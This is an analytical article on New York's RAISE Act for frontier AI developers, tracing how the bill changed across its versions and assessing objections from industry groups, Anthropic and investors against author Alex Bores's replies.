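# Industry opposition to New York's RAISE Act and Alex Bores's replies

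## What the bill required and who opposed it

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law that sets safety and reporting duties for the companies that train the most powerful AI models. Both houses of the legislature passed it on 12 June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul then pressed for a rewrite. Its text closely followed SB 53, California's law on the same subject, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 therefore differs a good deal from the bill the legislature first approved. The industry's letters of May and June 2025 concerned earlier versions. There were three, so it matters which one each critic was addressing.

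Alex Bores, a Democratic State Assembly member from Manhattan, wrote the bill, and Andrew Gounardes, a state senator from Brooklyn, sponsored it in the Senate. Bores has a master's degree in computer science and worked for several years at the data-analysis company Palantir, then at startups, before entering politics. He said the bill grew out of the safety commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, he said companies had skipped proper safety checks and released models without public safety documents.

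### The duties in the passed bill

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) passed as print S6953-B. It imposes duties only on a "large developer", meaning a party that has trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total compute cost on training such models. A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 computational operations to train, at a compute cost above $100 million, or one made from such a model by knowledge distillation at a compute cost above $5 million. Knowledge distillation means training a smaller model on a larger one, or on its outputs, so that it gains similar abilities. "Compute cost" is what the developer reasonably assesses the computing for the final training run would cost at average published US cloud prices.

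A company must meet both parts of the test to count as a large developer. One that spent $6 million distilling somebody else's frontier model would own a frontier model but would have no obligations under the bill until its own total spending passed $100 million. Universities doing academic research are exempt. The legislative tracking firm MultiState expected the bill to reach OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and few others (*New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*, 2025). Transformer added Safe Superintelligence, a research company without revenue, as a likely case, because the test is based on spending rather than sales. The bill applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, wherever the developer is based.

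Nearly every duty in the bill refers to "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a large developer causes or materially enables by using, storing or releasing a frontier model. The harm must also result from either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acts with no meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it. A billion-dollar cyberattack that people direct with a model's help seems to fall outside this definition. When another person inflicts the harm, it counts against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable result of those activities, and a different design, better security or better safety protocols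 could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

In the order of the bill's text, a large developer must do the following:

1. Write, follow and publish a safety plan (the "safety and security protocol") before deploying a frontier model. The plan describes protections against critical harm, cybersecurity, and the tests for dangerous abilities in detail, and it names senior staff who answer for compliance. The developer may black out trade secrets and some other matter in the public copy. The attorney general and the state's homeland security division can ask for a copy with only the redactions that federal law requires.
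2. Keep records of its safety tests and their results, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, for as long as the model is in use plus five years.
3. Put appropriate safeguards in place against an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
4. Hold back any frontier model whose deployment would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
5. Review the safety plan every year, and publish it again after any material change.
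6. Report each safety incident to the attorney general and the homeland security division within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning facts that give reason to believe it happened.

The developer also must not knowingly make false or misleading statements in these documents. A safety incident is either critical harm or one of four events: a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), a critical failure of controls, or unauthorized use. These four count only when they give demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm, so a developer would not have to report an ordinary malfunction within 72 hours.

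The ban on deployment is the strongest of these duties and the least precise. The bill does not define "unreasonable". Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general read "reasonable", a common problem in law. A developer whose tests found nothing wrong could still face a claim that the risk was unreasonable. Some summaries describe a narrower ban than the one in the text. MultiState said it covered models that the developer itself determines to be too risky, and Transformer tied it to the company's own test results. "Deploy" also includes the developer's own use of a model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance, so a company could not avoid the ban by using a dangerous model only in-house.

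A court could impose a civil penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation of these duties and up to $30 million for any later one, depending on severity. It could also order the developer to stop. Only the attorney general could sue under the bill, which expressly gives private parties no right to sue. The bill also leaves other laws unchanged, so an injured person would keep any claims available under them.

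### What changed before passage

The March version of the bill was stricter. In their newspaper essay *The time for smart, responsible AI regulation is now*, Bores and Gounardes summarized it as four responsibilities: have a safety plan, have a third party audit it, disclose critical incidents, and protect employees or contractors who flag risks. The audit requirement and the protections for employees and contractors were later dropped.

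The legislature amended the bill in two rounds. Open States' bill-tracking page *A 6453* (2025) dates Bores's Assembly bill to 5 March 2025, its first amended print (A) to 16 May and its second (B) to 9 June. Open States' *S 6953* (2025) dates the Senate's print A to 3 June and its print B to 9 June. Companion bills normally have the same text, so the first round of changes was probably public in the Assembly from mid-May.

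| Provision | Introduced bill (March) | Print A (16 May / 3 June) | Passed bill, print B (9 June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ban on contracts that shift liability | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Compute cost" covers | All computing used in training | All computing used in training | The final training run |
| Highest fine, first / later violation | 5% / 15% of total compute cost | $10 million / $30 million | $10 million / $30 million |
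| Distilled model counts as a frontier model | At any cost | At any cost | Above $5 million |
| Harm by another person counts if the developer | Made it substantially easier or more likely | Made it substantially easier or more likely | Was a substantial factor in a foreseeable, preventable harm |

As first printed in March, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) capped fines at 5% for a first violation and 15% for later ones, as a share of everything a developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models. The June version replaced these percentages with fixed caps of $10 million and $30 million. This lowered the caps for developers that had spent more than $200 million and raised them for those that had spent less. For a first violation, the cap fell from $50 million to $10 million for a developer with $1 billion in compute costs, but rose from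 $5 million to $10 million for one that had just passed the $100 million threshold. The change thus helped the biggest spenders, who were the most likely to come under the bill.

The New York State Senate's print S6953-A, which already has the fixed fines, contains four provisions that were gone six days later, after the last round of changes. It requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year and publish the auditor's report. It bars retaliation against employees who warn of serious risks, with a penalty of up to $10,000 that goes to the employee. It voids any contract term by which a developer passes its liability under the act to customers in exchange for access to its products. It also requires newcomers to write a safety plan before they train their first model of qualifying size.

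A less prominent change limited "compute cost" to the final training run. This made both $100 million thresholds harder to reach, because developers' heavy spending on earlier experiments and failed runs no longer counted.

Bores's office told MultiState that the whistleblower section was removed because New York's labor law already covered most, if not all, of the same conduct. MultiState attributed the removal of the audits to concerns about their cost and effectiveness, and noted that an expert group advising California's governor had recommended third-party audits in a report released that same week.

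### The opponents

Tech:NYC, a trade group for New York technology companies, represented the industry locally. In an 18 June statement on the passed bill, its president, Julie Samuels, called the session's AI bills well-intentioned but burdensome, especially for startups (Tech:NYC, 2025).

National groups had already opposed the bill in a letter to legislative leaders dated 12 May, R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), which had nine signatories. Five were technology trade associations: the Chamber of Progress, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), the Business Software Alliance (BSA), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and NetChoice. The others were the startup advocacy group Engine, the think tanks R Street and TechFreedom, and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who signed as an individual. The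 letter addressed the bill as introduced, which included audits and fines based on compute cost. On 17 June, two of the associations appealed to Hochul against the passed bill, NetChoice in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (2025) and CCIA in a statement (2025).

The American Innovators Network is a coalition of AI startups and venture capital firms, including Andreessen Horowitz, a large California investor. It represents what it calls "Little Tech", meaning startups and their backers. City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025) reported that the network's memo to lawmakers opposed the RAISE Act together with two other AI bills, one on ethical and transparent AI and one on training data. Not every harm described in the memo can therefore be attributed to the RAISE Act. The network's campaign page, *Stop the RAISE Act*, also groups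 three bills and identifies Bores's bill by its print A number.

Bores first responded to the network by attacking Andreessen Horowitz. He told City & State that he would take no technology advice from a company that had hired Daniel Penny, whom a jury acquitted over Jordan Neely's death on the New York subway. This reply did not address the memo's claims.

New York venture investors wrote separately on 29 May, in a letter available as Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025). The letter has 31 signatures, ten of them from Union Square Ventures. Its tone is milder, asking legislators to reconsider the audit and liability provisions and offering to help. Eleven days later, the bill no longer required audits. The AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source model providers, developers and academics, sent its opposition on 10 June, one day after print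 B appeared.

AI companies' own positions are harder to classify. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised "some concerns" about unclear definitions and the risk to smaller companies. His criticism fell short of asking for a veto. Bores and Gounardes had quoted Anthropic in their essay as urging governments to regulate soon.

Some in the technology world supported the bill. Transformer listed labor groups, startups, investors and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as supporters, and cited polling in which 84% of New Yorkers backed the bill. In an interview for Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill*, Bores said that some venture firms and New York startups supported it, but he did not name them. The investors against the bill signed a public letter, so their opposition is easier to verify.

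### The charge that the bill was rushed

After the bill passed, the Chamber of Progress called it "rushed". Bores described ten months of drafting. He told Tech Brew that he sent a first draft to all the major AI developers in August 2024 and received their proposed edits, then did the same with a second draft in December. He said more edits followed after the bill was published in March, with amendments in May and June. Parts of this account are easy to confirm. The amended versions of the bill exist, and Transformer rejected the claim that the bill was rushed, saying it had first covered the bill in January.

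Some critics also complained that there had been no public hearing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *RTFB* that New York bills do not usually get one, and that this bill had been public for months and had received a floor debate.

The charge is stronger against the final text. Print B appeared on 9 June and passed on 12 June. According to Open States, the Senate took the bill out of its technology committee, sent it through the Rules committee and voted on it, all on 12 June. Three days is little time to study a new definition of compute cost or a new test for harm by third parties. But most of the substantial changes in that print eased the burden on developers, so the haste mainly hurt the people who had wanted the audits and whistleblower protections.

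Bores also complained about the process, telling Transformer that some groups gave "very substantive engagement" on his drafts while others offered no edits and later spent heavily to kill the bill. He was referring in particular to "venture capital groups in California," whose approach he compared to that of the tobacco and oil industries. He did not name the firms in that interview, and the American Innovators Network did not answer Transformer's requests for comment, so this is one side's account. Declining to edit a bill does not make a group's objections wrong, and an investor who thinks a state should not regulate AI models at all has little reason to help improve the wording.

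## Claims about startups, compliance costs and fines

### The $100 million threshold

After the bill passed, the Chamber of Progress said it would "be an eviction notice" for New York's AI startups, Transformer reported. The American Innovators Network explains the reasoning behind such warnings in *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, a page of "myths" and "facts" where it asks readers to tell Hochul to veto the bill. The network argues that the $100 million threshold offers little protection because it counts costs over a company's entire life, including all the research behind its models, "so every startup will eventually be covered". It also says that the bill covers distilled models costing just $5 million, and that more efficient and collaborative training will bring smaller developers up to the threshold.

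Bores answered the startup claim in a post preserved in a University of Pittsburgh archive of legislators' posts. He wrote that the bill applies only to companies spending over $100 million on compute for the final training runs of frontier models, "a very small, highly-resourced group". He said lobbyists were spreading a falsehood.

The passed bill's two-part test for a large developer settles most of this. Four imaginary companies, all active in New York, would fare as follows:

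| Company | Has it trained a frontier model? | Compute cost that counts | Does the bill apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A startup distils one model from a frontier model for $8 million | Yes | $8 million | No |
| A firm does ten training runs at $15 million each, without distillation | No, since no run costs over $100 million | None | No |
| A firm does one $120 million run above 10^26 operations | Yes | $120 million | Yes |
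| A firm distils twenty models from a frontier model at $6 million each | Yes | $120 million | Yes |

The firm with ten runs has spent $150 million, more than any of the others, but has no duties under the bill. If it had distilled those ten models from a frontier model, all $150 million would count and the bill would apply. The bill would not cover a firm that distilled thirty models at $4 million each, because each model cost less than the $5 million minimum.

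The network is right that spending accumulates over a company's life, because the bill sets no time limit and never resets the total. The network is wrong about research, since only final training runs count. Its claim fits earlier versions of the bill somewhat better, but even those counted only spending on computing for frontier models. A startup that builds an app on somebody else's model adds nothing to its total, however long it operates. The $5 million figure is accurate as part of the definition of a frontier model, but the network leaves out the second test, which the startup in the first row does not meet.

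Bores is right that the bill applies only to companies with very large computing budgets. His wording suggests a few giant training runs, but the last row shows that a company could also come under the bill through many modest ones. Such a company might struggle to tell whether the bill applied to it. Training on a larger model's output counts as distillation if the smaller model ends up with "similar or equivalent capabilities", a phrase the bill does not define. The company would also need to know whether the larger model was itself a frontier model, and the bill does not require developers to publish what a training run cost.

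The prediction that greater efficiency would bring companies to the bill's $100 million threshold is doubtful. The bill values computing at market rates at the start of training. When computing gets cheaper, the same run costs less and may drop below the threshold, so companies would have to spend more to reach it.

The coalition letter of 12 May, which the R Street Institute published, cited more than 2,000 AI startups in New York, including 35 worth over $1 billion that had together raised over $17 billion, an average of nearly $490 million each. A company with that average funding would have to spend about a fifth of it on final training runs of frontier models before the bill applied, and the signatories named no New York startup that had done so. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues in a commentary that very few startups have nine-figure compute budgets, and that those that do can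 probably afford to write a safety plan and follow it.

In January 2026, after the legislative fight had ended, the law firm Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) still warned that duties designed for "enterprise-scale operations" could be out of proportion for early-stage companies. That may be true of the duties, but a company that has spent $100 million on training is a poor example of a resource-constrained one. The amended law instead applies a test of annual revenue above $500 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

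### Startups as customers

The bill could hurt startups that have no duties under it, because many build their products on models they pay large developers to use. If a developer delays a release, raises its prices or keeps a model out of New York, those startups suffer too. The coalition's signatories made this argument when they warned of a slowdown of "the entire AI stack" and said companies might hesitate to deploy advanced tools in the state.

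Bores usually replies by pointing to the $100 million threshold, which does not address this claim. The strength of the claim depends on how much the duties would delay a release. Publishing a safety plan and keeping test records should not take long for a company that already tests its models. The ban on deployment could stop a release, but only if the model creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The signatories also suggested that developers might need official approval before introducing or updating a model, but no version of the bill requires this.

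Encode, an advocacy group that backed the bill, argued instead that it would help startups by making them more confident that the models they build on are safe. Neither side offered evidence of the size of these effects. The claim that the bill would hurt startups indirectly is more plausible than the claim that it would hurt them directly, but it is still a prediction about what a few large companies would choose to do.

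### The objection to audits

Both letters in May objected mainly to the audits. The coalition said that yearly independent audits would be barriers to entry and would hurt "upstart model developers" most. In their letter of 29 May, which Empire Report published, the New York investors described the supply of qualified AI auditors as "nascent at best" and predicted bottlenecks that would delay development. They also feared that an unproven auditing industry would gain power over product decisions, which would benefit established corporations.

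The shortage of auditors was a fair worry, particularly as the bill required auditors to follow "best practices" without specifying whose. But only a handful of developers would have needed an audit each year. The coalition also treated the audits as a requirement before release, whereas the introduced bill required them yearly, starting no earlier than 90 days after a developer first qualified. The auditor would have assessed compliance and recommended improvements but could not have blocked a model. However, the auditor's report would have been public, and the attorney general could have used any failings it listed.

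Both letters described the bill correctly on the basic point, but their objection to the audits no longer applied once print B dropped them. The American Innovators Network's veto page still warns that compliance could require "external review", though the passed bill doesn't require any.

### How many hours compliance would take

Will Rinehart gave the most concrete estimate of the compliance work in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets. He estimated that a frontier model company would need 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. He described the first-year figure as effectively one full-time employee.

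Rinehart got these numbers by asking leading language models to read the bill and estimate the hours. He had tried the approach three months earlier in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), where he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to play compliance officers and compared their answers with official estimates for other rules. He called the results "heroic" and offered them as a gut check, which seems the right amount of trust to put in them. A model can list the tasks a law creates and suggest a rough scale for each, but Rinehart did not compare the answers with the records of any company that had done the work.

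The wide spread in the estimates for New York may reflect differences between the models more than how unpredictable the law could be, which is how Rinehart interpreted it. The models also varied widely in his March test of a narrower federal reporting rule, which produced 280 hours from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude.

Rinehart also seems to have worked from an outdated version of the bill. His article appeared on 11 June, two days after print B, but it describes outside audits, whistleblower protections and fines of 5% and 15% of compute cost. Only the introduced bill had all of these. One of the models may have read print A instead. *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, an unsigned answer from Claude shared online, combines audits with fixed fines, as only print A did. Its estimates of 2,100 to 2,800 hours for the first year and 1,200 to 1,600 thereafter almost exactly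 match the top of Rinehart's ranges, but it does not carry his name, so the link is a guess.

Claude's arithmetic is also wrong. Its items add up to 1,900 to 2,600 hours for the first year and 800 to 1,115 for each later year. The passed bill dropped three of the duties Claude counted: audits, employee protections and safety plans before a first large training run. Without them, the total is 1,250 to 1,750 hours for the first year and 490 to 680 for each later year.

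Even the highest estimate, 2,810 hours, is small next to the cost of training. At $148 an hour, the rate Rinehart quoted in March for outside cybersecurity consultants, that time would cost about $416,000, or 0.4% of a $100 million training run. At $1,000 an hour, a deliberately high assumption, it would cost $2.8 million, still under 3%. Rinehart's numbers therefore support Bores's case more than the claim of a crushing burden.

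The hours spent on documents and reports exclude most of the cost of safety tests, of security strong enough to stop "sophisticated actors", and of any delay to a product. A developer would pay little extra if it already does this work, but could pay a lot if it does not. The American Innovators Network undercuts its own argument when it says that many developers already follow internal safety protocols and that the bill "duplicates existing safeguards". If so, the added cost is mostly paperwork.

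### Jack Clark's objections and Bores's answers

Anthropic, whose policy on AI safety was otherwise close to Bores's, raised more careful objections. In June 2025, after the bill passed, Jack Clark listed the company's concerns in a thread on X. Bores replied there that the public safety threats Anthropic usually stressed "seem surprisingly absent here".

Clark called some of the bill's key definitions "overly broad/unclear", which would make it hard to know how to comply. Opponents of the bill soon repeated the phrase, and the libertarian Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* quoted it as a warning from a company friendly to regulation. In response to the general complaint about vagueness, Encode argued that detailed technical rules would quickly become outdated, and that courts already understand standards such as "unreasonable risk" from other areas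 of law.

That is a reasonable defense of flexible wording, but Clark has the stronger argument on this point. Courts have applied those standards to cars and drugs, which have long accident records, while frontier models have no such record. Even Bores, the bill's author, described its central ban more narrowly than the text does, as did some of the summaries. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, he wrote that companies must not release models that "their own tests find" would unreasonably risk catastrophe.

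Clark thought the bill's definition of a safety incident was too broad and its 72-hour reporting deadline too short. Clark expected companies to file needless reports that would distract from serious problems. Bores replied that New York's financial firms already report cyber incidents on the same timeline, and that the bill requires only a short initial report.

Like the RAISE Act, the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents to the state. Small firms get relief from several other parts of the financial rule, but not from this one. A bank's 72 hours start once it has determined that a cybersecurity incident has occurred, while an AI developer's could start as soon as it had facts supporting a reasonable belief that a safety incident had occurred. The financial rule also has more concrete triggers,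 such as ransomware in a material part of a firm's systems. The RAISE Act's trigger is "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of critical harm, which is harder to recognize quickly.

Bores was right about the contents of the report. A developer would have to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short, plain description. The financial rule also requires firms to keep the regulator updated. The European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers allows 2 to 15 days depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), but it also requires a root cause analysis, regular updates and a final report. New York's deadline is strict for less serious cases, but the bill requires little paperwork. Clark's worry about excess reports still holds, because the bill penalizes developers for missing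 a report but not for filing an unnecessary one.

Clark said it was unclear whether a company with a deficient safety plan would get a right to cure, which is a guaranteed chance to fix a violation before any penalty. Bores did not claim that it would. He argued that enforcement by the attorney general combined with a right to cure would be "effectively toothless" and could be uneven.

The bill as passed contains no right to cure violations. Bores's argument is strong for the release of a dangerous model, because a right to cure would let a company ignore the rule until somebody caught it. His argument is weaker for a plan with a missing section, which the company could correct in a week without harm to anyone. The legislature could have let companies cure only defects in documents, but neither man proposed that in the exchange.

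Clark warned of multi-million-dollar fines for "minor, technical violations" and called this a real risk to smaller companies. Bores called the warning scaremongering, arguing that courts typically reserve maximum fines for severe violations.

Because the bill ties penalties to severity, a court should not fine a company millions for publishing a revised plan a few days late. But the bill sets the same ceiling for every kind of breach, from a missed yearly review to the release of a dangerous model, and does not specify how to count repeated violations. New York's financial rule gives much more guidance, listing factors such as good faith, cooperation, whether the violation was inadvertent and the firm's financial resources. The bill's text therefore permits what Clark feared but makes it unlikely. As for "smaller companies", any company facing these fines would have spent over $100 million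 on computing, so the $10 million maximum for a first violation would be less than a tenth of that. The amended law cut the ceilings to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster noted.

The coalition had separately objected in May that the bill tied fines to compute spending and "personnel headcount". The introduced bill did tie fines to compute spending, but its closest provision to a headcount-based fine was a penalty for retaliating against employees. The passed bill contains neither provision.

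### The comparison with Europe

In a statement of 21 August, *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores* (2025), the two sponsors made a new argument based on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. They said opponents had called safeguards like the RAISE Act bad for business or impossible to follow, and that the decision of "dozens of major developers" to sign the code voluntarily showed that this "was always a lie".

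About 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU code, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August. Many of them were small or did not train frontier models, so "dozens of major developers" is an exaggeration. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all likely to fall under the New York bill, as full signatories. Elon Musk's xAI, also likely to be covered, signed only the safety and security chapter, having accused the rest of the code of "overreach", according to TechInformed. That is the chapter that resembles the RAISE Act, so four of the five companies MultiState had named accepted comparable duties.

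The fifth, Meta, refused. Kroet (2025) reported in July that Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". TechInformed found no Chinese developers on the list either.

The signatures are decent evidence that the largest developers considered such duties workable, but poor evidence that the duties are cheap. The Code is voluntary, but it helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that does not sign must show compliance in other ways, and may face more requests for information and for access to its models. A company could therefore find the Code costly and still sign to avoid a heavier burden. The signatories also may not have carried out the duties by August. The Commission said some would need time to implement the measures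 in full, and promised to treat them as acting in good faith in the meantime.

The EU safety chapter hardly affects startups, since it covers only the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Those companies would have less to do to comply with New York's law if they had already written a safety plan and an incident procedure for the EU. This overlap would have been a better argument about cost than the one the sponsors made.

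## Claims about liability, lost innovation and conflicting state laws

### Liability for other people's misuse

NetChoice told Hochul that the bill would make developers answer for other people's crimes. It argued that nobody holds a carmaker liable when a driver speeds, or a software company when a criminal writes a fraudulent letter on a word processor. The signatories of the May coalition letter published by the R Street Institute also used the carmaker comparison, and added that a developer would be responsible even for misuse of applications that others had built on its model.

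The bill as passed does not require developers to compensate anybody. Under the New York State Senate's final text, print B, only the attorney general can sue, and only over the bill's duties. A developer could have to pay a penalty even if nobody was harmed, for instance for releasing a model without publishing a safety plan. A developer that had met all its duties could owe nothing under the bill after a disaster. It could also argue that another person or factor was responsible.

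Strangers' crimes still matter, because they can count as critical harm. Suppose terrorists use a frontier model to help make a pathogen, and 200 people die. Those deaths would count as the result of the developer's activities only if all of the following were true:

- The developer's activities were a substantial factor. If the terrorists could have found the same instructions in a library, this would be hard to show.
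- The attack was reasonably foreseeable "as a probable consequence" of those activities. A misuse that was merely possible does not seem to be enough.
- A different design, better security or better safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

NetChoice warned of liability for "unforeseen, creative misuses", but the foreseeability condition rules that out. Its examples, such as a speeding driver, also fall far short of injuring 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage. The coalition had better grounds for complaint because it was writing about the bill as introduced in the New York State Senate. Under that version, harm caused by a stranger counted if the developer had made it "substantially easier or more likely". A general-purpose tool makes many things easier, good and bad, and the bill did not require that the developer could have foreseen the crime.

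The carmaker comparison also undermines the argument it was meant to support. Carmakers are not liable when drivers speed, but American courts do hold them liable for defective designs, and federal rules require them to fit seatbelts and report safety defects. Gounardes used the comparison this way on the day the bill passed, asking in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025) whether parents would let a child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags. Carmakers do have the advantage of knowing what a crash test involves and what counts as passing it.

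The bill could still increase developers' liability indirectly. Injured people would keep their right to sue under other laws, and their lawyers might cite a breach of the RAISE Act, or a weakness admitted in a published safety plan, as evidence of negligence. This argument is narrower and better than the one the trade groups made.

CCIA also claimed on 17 June that the bill would "eliminate the legal protections" developers use to manage the risk of misuse. Nothing in the passed bill fits this description, though the ban on shifting liability by contract, which was still in the New York State Senate's print A, does. CCIA did not name the clause, but it appears to have attacked this ban, which legislators had removed eight days earlier.

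### Open models

CCIA thought the loss of these protections would be "especially harmful" for publicly shared models. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their computers and alter it. The developer cannot watch how others use the model or take it back.

The AI Alliance based its case against the bill on this lack of control, arguing that developers could not prevent misuse when other people run the models and build the applications. It predicted that providers of free models would respond by barring New York companies from using them. Those companies would have to pay for a closed model or use an outdated one. The Alliance called this a "de facto ban" on large open models in the state.

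The bill's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for modification and copying, so publishing the weights counts as deployment. Some of the duties are much harder to meet for an open model than others:

| Duty in the passed bill | Effect of publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| Test whether people could misuse or modify the model | Outsiders can retrain the model in ways the developer never tried |
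| Put appropriate safeguards in place | Users can strip out many safeguards |
| Do not deploy at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer cannot withdraw the model if a danger appears later |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | The developer sees few of the incidents, but the clock starts only when it learns of one |
| Protect the model against theft and intrusion | Little effect, as the duty covers only models within the developer's control |

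The safeguards and the ban on deployment are the main difficulty. If two companies trained equally capable models, and one kept its model on its own servers while the other released its model openly, only the first could block suspicious users and add filters later. A court might therefore find the closed release lawful and the open release unreasonably risky. Supporters of the bill could reply that the open release is in fact riskier. The Alliance could answer that openness also has benefits, and the bill does not specify how to weigh them.

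"De facto ban" is still an exaggeration. The deployment ban would stop an open release only if the developer was large enough to qualify and the release created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer might not avoid the bill by prohibiting New Yorkers from using its model, however. The bill applies to a model "operating in whole or in part" in the state, and one New Yorker running a downloaded copy might be enough to meet that condition.

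Bores did not discuss open models in his Transformer op-ed or his Tech Brew interview. Print B addressed part of the objection by setting a stricter test for harm by other people. The amended law addresses more of it. It has no ban on deployment, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) limits the cybersecurity duty to "unreleased model weights".

The Alliance also called the number of operations used in training "a bad proxy for actual risk", because developers keep finding ways to build stronger models with less computing. That is a fair criticism of any fixed threshold. The bill covers distillation, which is one way to make a powerful model cheaply, but misses models trained efficiently from scratch. This criticism implies that the bill covers too few models, although the Alliance wanted it to cover none.

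Computing has a practical advantage as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins. Dangerous abilities can only be measured by testing for them, and the threshold exists to decide who has to test. The developer of a very large but harmless model would have to do some paperwork but could still release it. The amended law keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, as does the leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, that bill would at least let a federal official raise the threshold by regulation.

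### Whether companies and capital would leave

Tech:NYC warned that the bill would "squander our state's position as a leader in AI" and keep finance, advertising and medicine from adopting the latest tools. It predicted that New York would be at a competitive disadvantage but did not say companies would move. The Chamber of Progress and its cosignatories said legal uncertainty would "significantly deter investment". CCIA said many projects would shut down or leave the state, and the AI Alliance said there might be a "flight of AI developers".

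Bores replied in his op-ed that competition pushes AI companies to shorten their safety tests. In his example, Company A spends six months on tests, Company B spends three and launches first, and Company A loses customers. Company A then cuts its next round of tests to three months, and later rounds to two and then one. He wrote that AI developers were already shortening their tests, and argued that a legal minimum would let a careful company stay careful without losing customers to its rivals.

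The passed bill only partly supports this argument, because it sets no minimum length or standard for tests. Each developer writes its own safety plan, and a company could plan for one month of testing from the start. It would have to follow that plan and publish any material change, so it could not quietly cut its tests to match a rival's. The only other provisions that would stop a race are the requirement for appropriate safeguards and the ban on unreasonably risky releases, and both depend on what a court considers reasonable.

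Bores cited New York's cybersecurity rules as evidence that regulation does not drive companies away, writing that "Wall Street did not relocate to Delaware." The state imposed requirements on financial institutions in 2017, and in 2019 it passed the SHIELD Act, which requires any business holding New Yorkers' data to protect it. Companies must run a security program, document it and notify the authorities of breaches.

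The duties are similar enough for the comparison to be useful, and it refutes the idea that any such rule drives an industry out of a state. But it proves less than Bores suggests. Banks have many reasons to stay in New York, and he gave no figures on what the rules cost them or on how many smaller firms grew elsewhere. The cybersecurity rules also regulate how a company protects its systems and data, whereas the RAISE Act's deployment ban could stop a company from selling its main product.

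The stronger reply to the threat of relocation is that the bill's scope depends on where people use a model, not only on where its developer has offices. A developer that moved its offices from Manhattan to New Jersey but kept serving New York customers would have the same duties, and a developer in San Francisco already has them. To avoid these duties, a company would have to give up the New York market, including the banks and hospitals that Tech:NYC was worried about.

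The coalition's signatories objected that the bill would regulate developers nationwide, whatever their ties to New York. This was a reasonable objection to the introduced bill, which had no section on scope. Print A added one. But developers could not avoid a nationwide law by leaving New York, so this objection weakens the prediction that they would move.

A company might still launch a new model later in New York than elsewhere, and investors might avoid the state because they misunderstand the law. None of the groups gave an example of a company that planned to do either. The amended law does not take effect until January 2027, so the predictions cannot be tested yet.

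### The call for one national rule

NetChoice made both a legal and a practical argument against a patchwork of state laws. It called AI "a quintessential instrument of interstate and international commerce" and said that "potentially contradictory" state laws would create a compliance nightmare. It asked for a federal approach instead.

The argument that the RAISE Act unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce looks weak. Courts can strike down a state law that discriminates against out-of-state businesses or burdens interstate commerce far more than its local benefits justify. The RAISE Act applies the same rules to developers inside and outside New York. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though the ban mostly affected farms in other states.

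The practical argument is better, but it applied poorly to New York's bill in June 2025, when no other state had a frontier model law for it to contradict. California passed one that September, and New York then aligned its own law with it, though some differences remain. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and California gives them 15 days, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). These deadlines don't conflict, because a developer can meet both by reporting within 72 hours. Following both laws still takes extra work, which will grow if many more states add their own versions.

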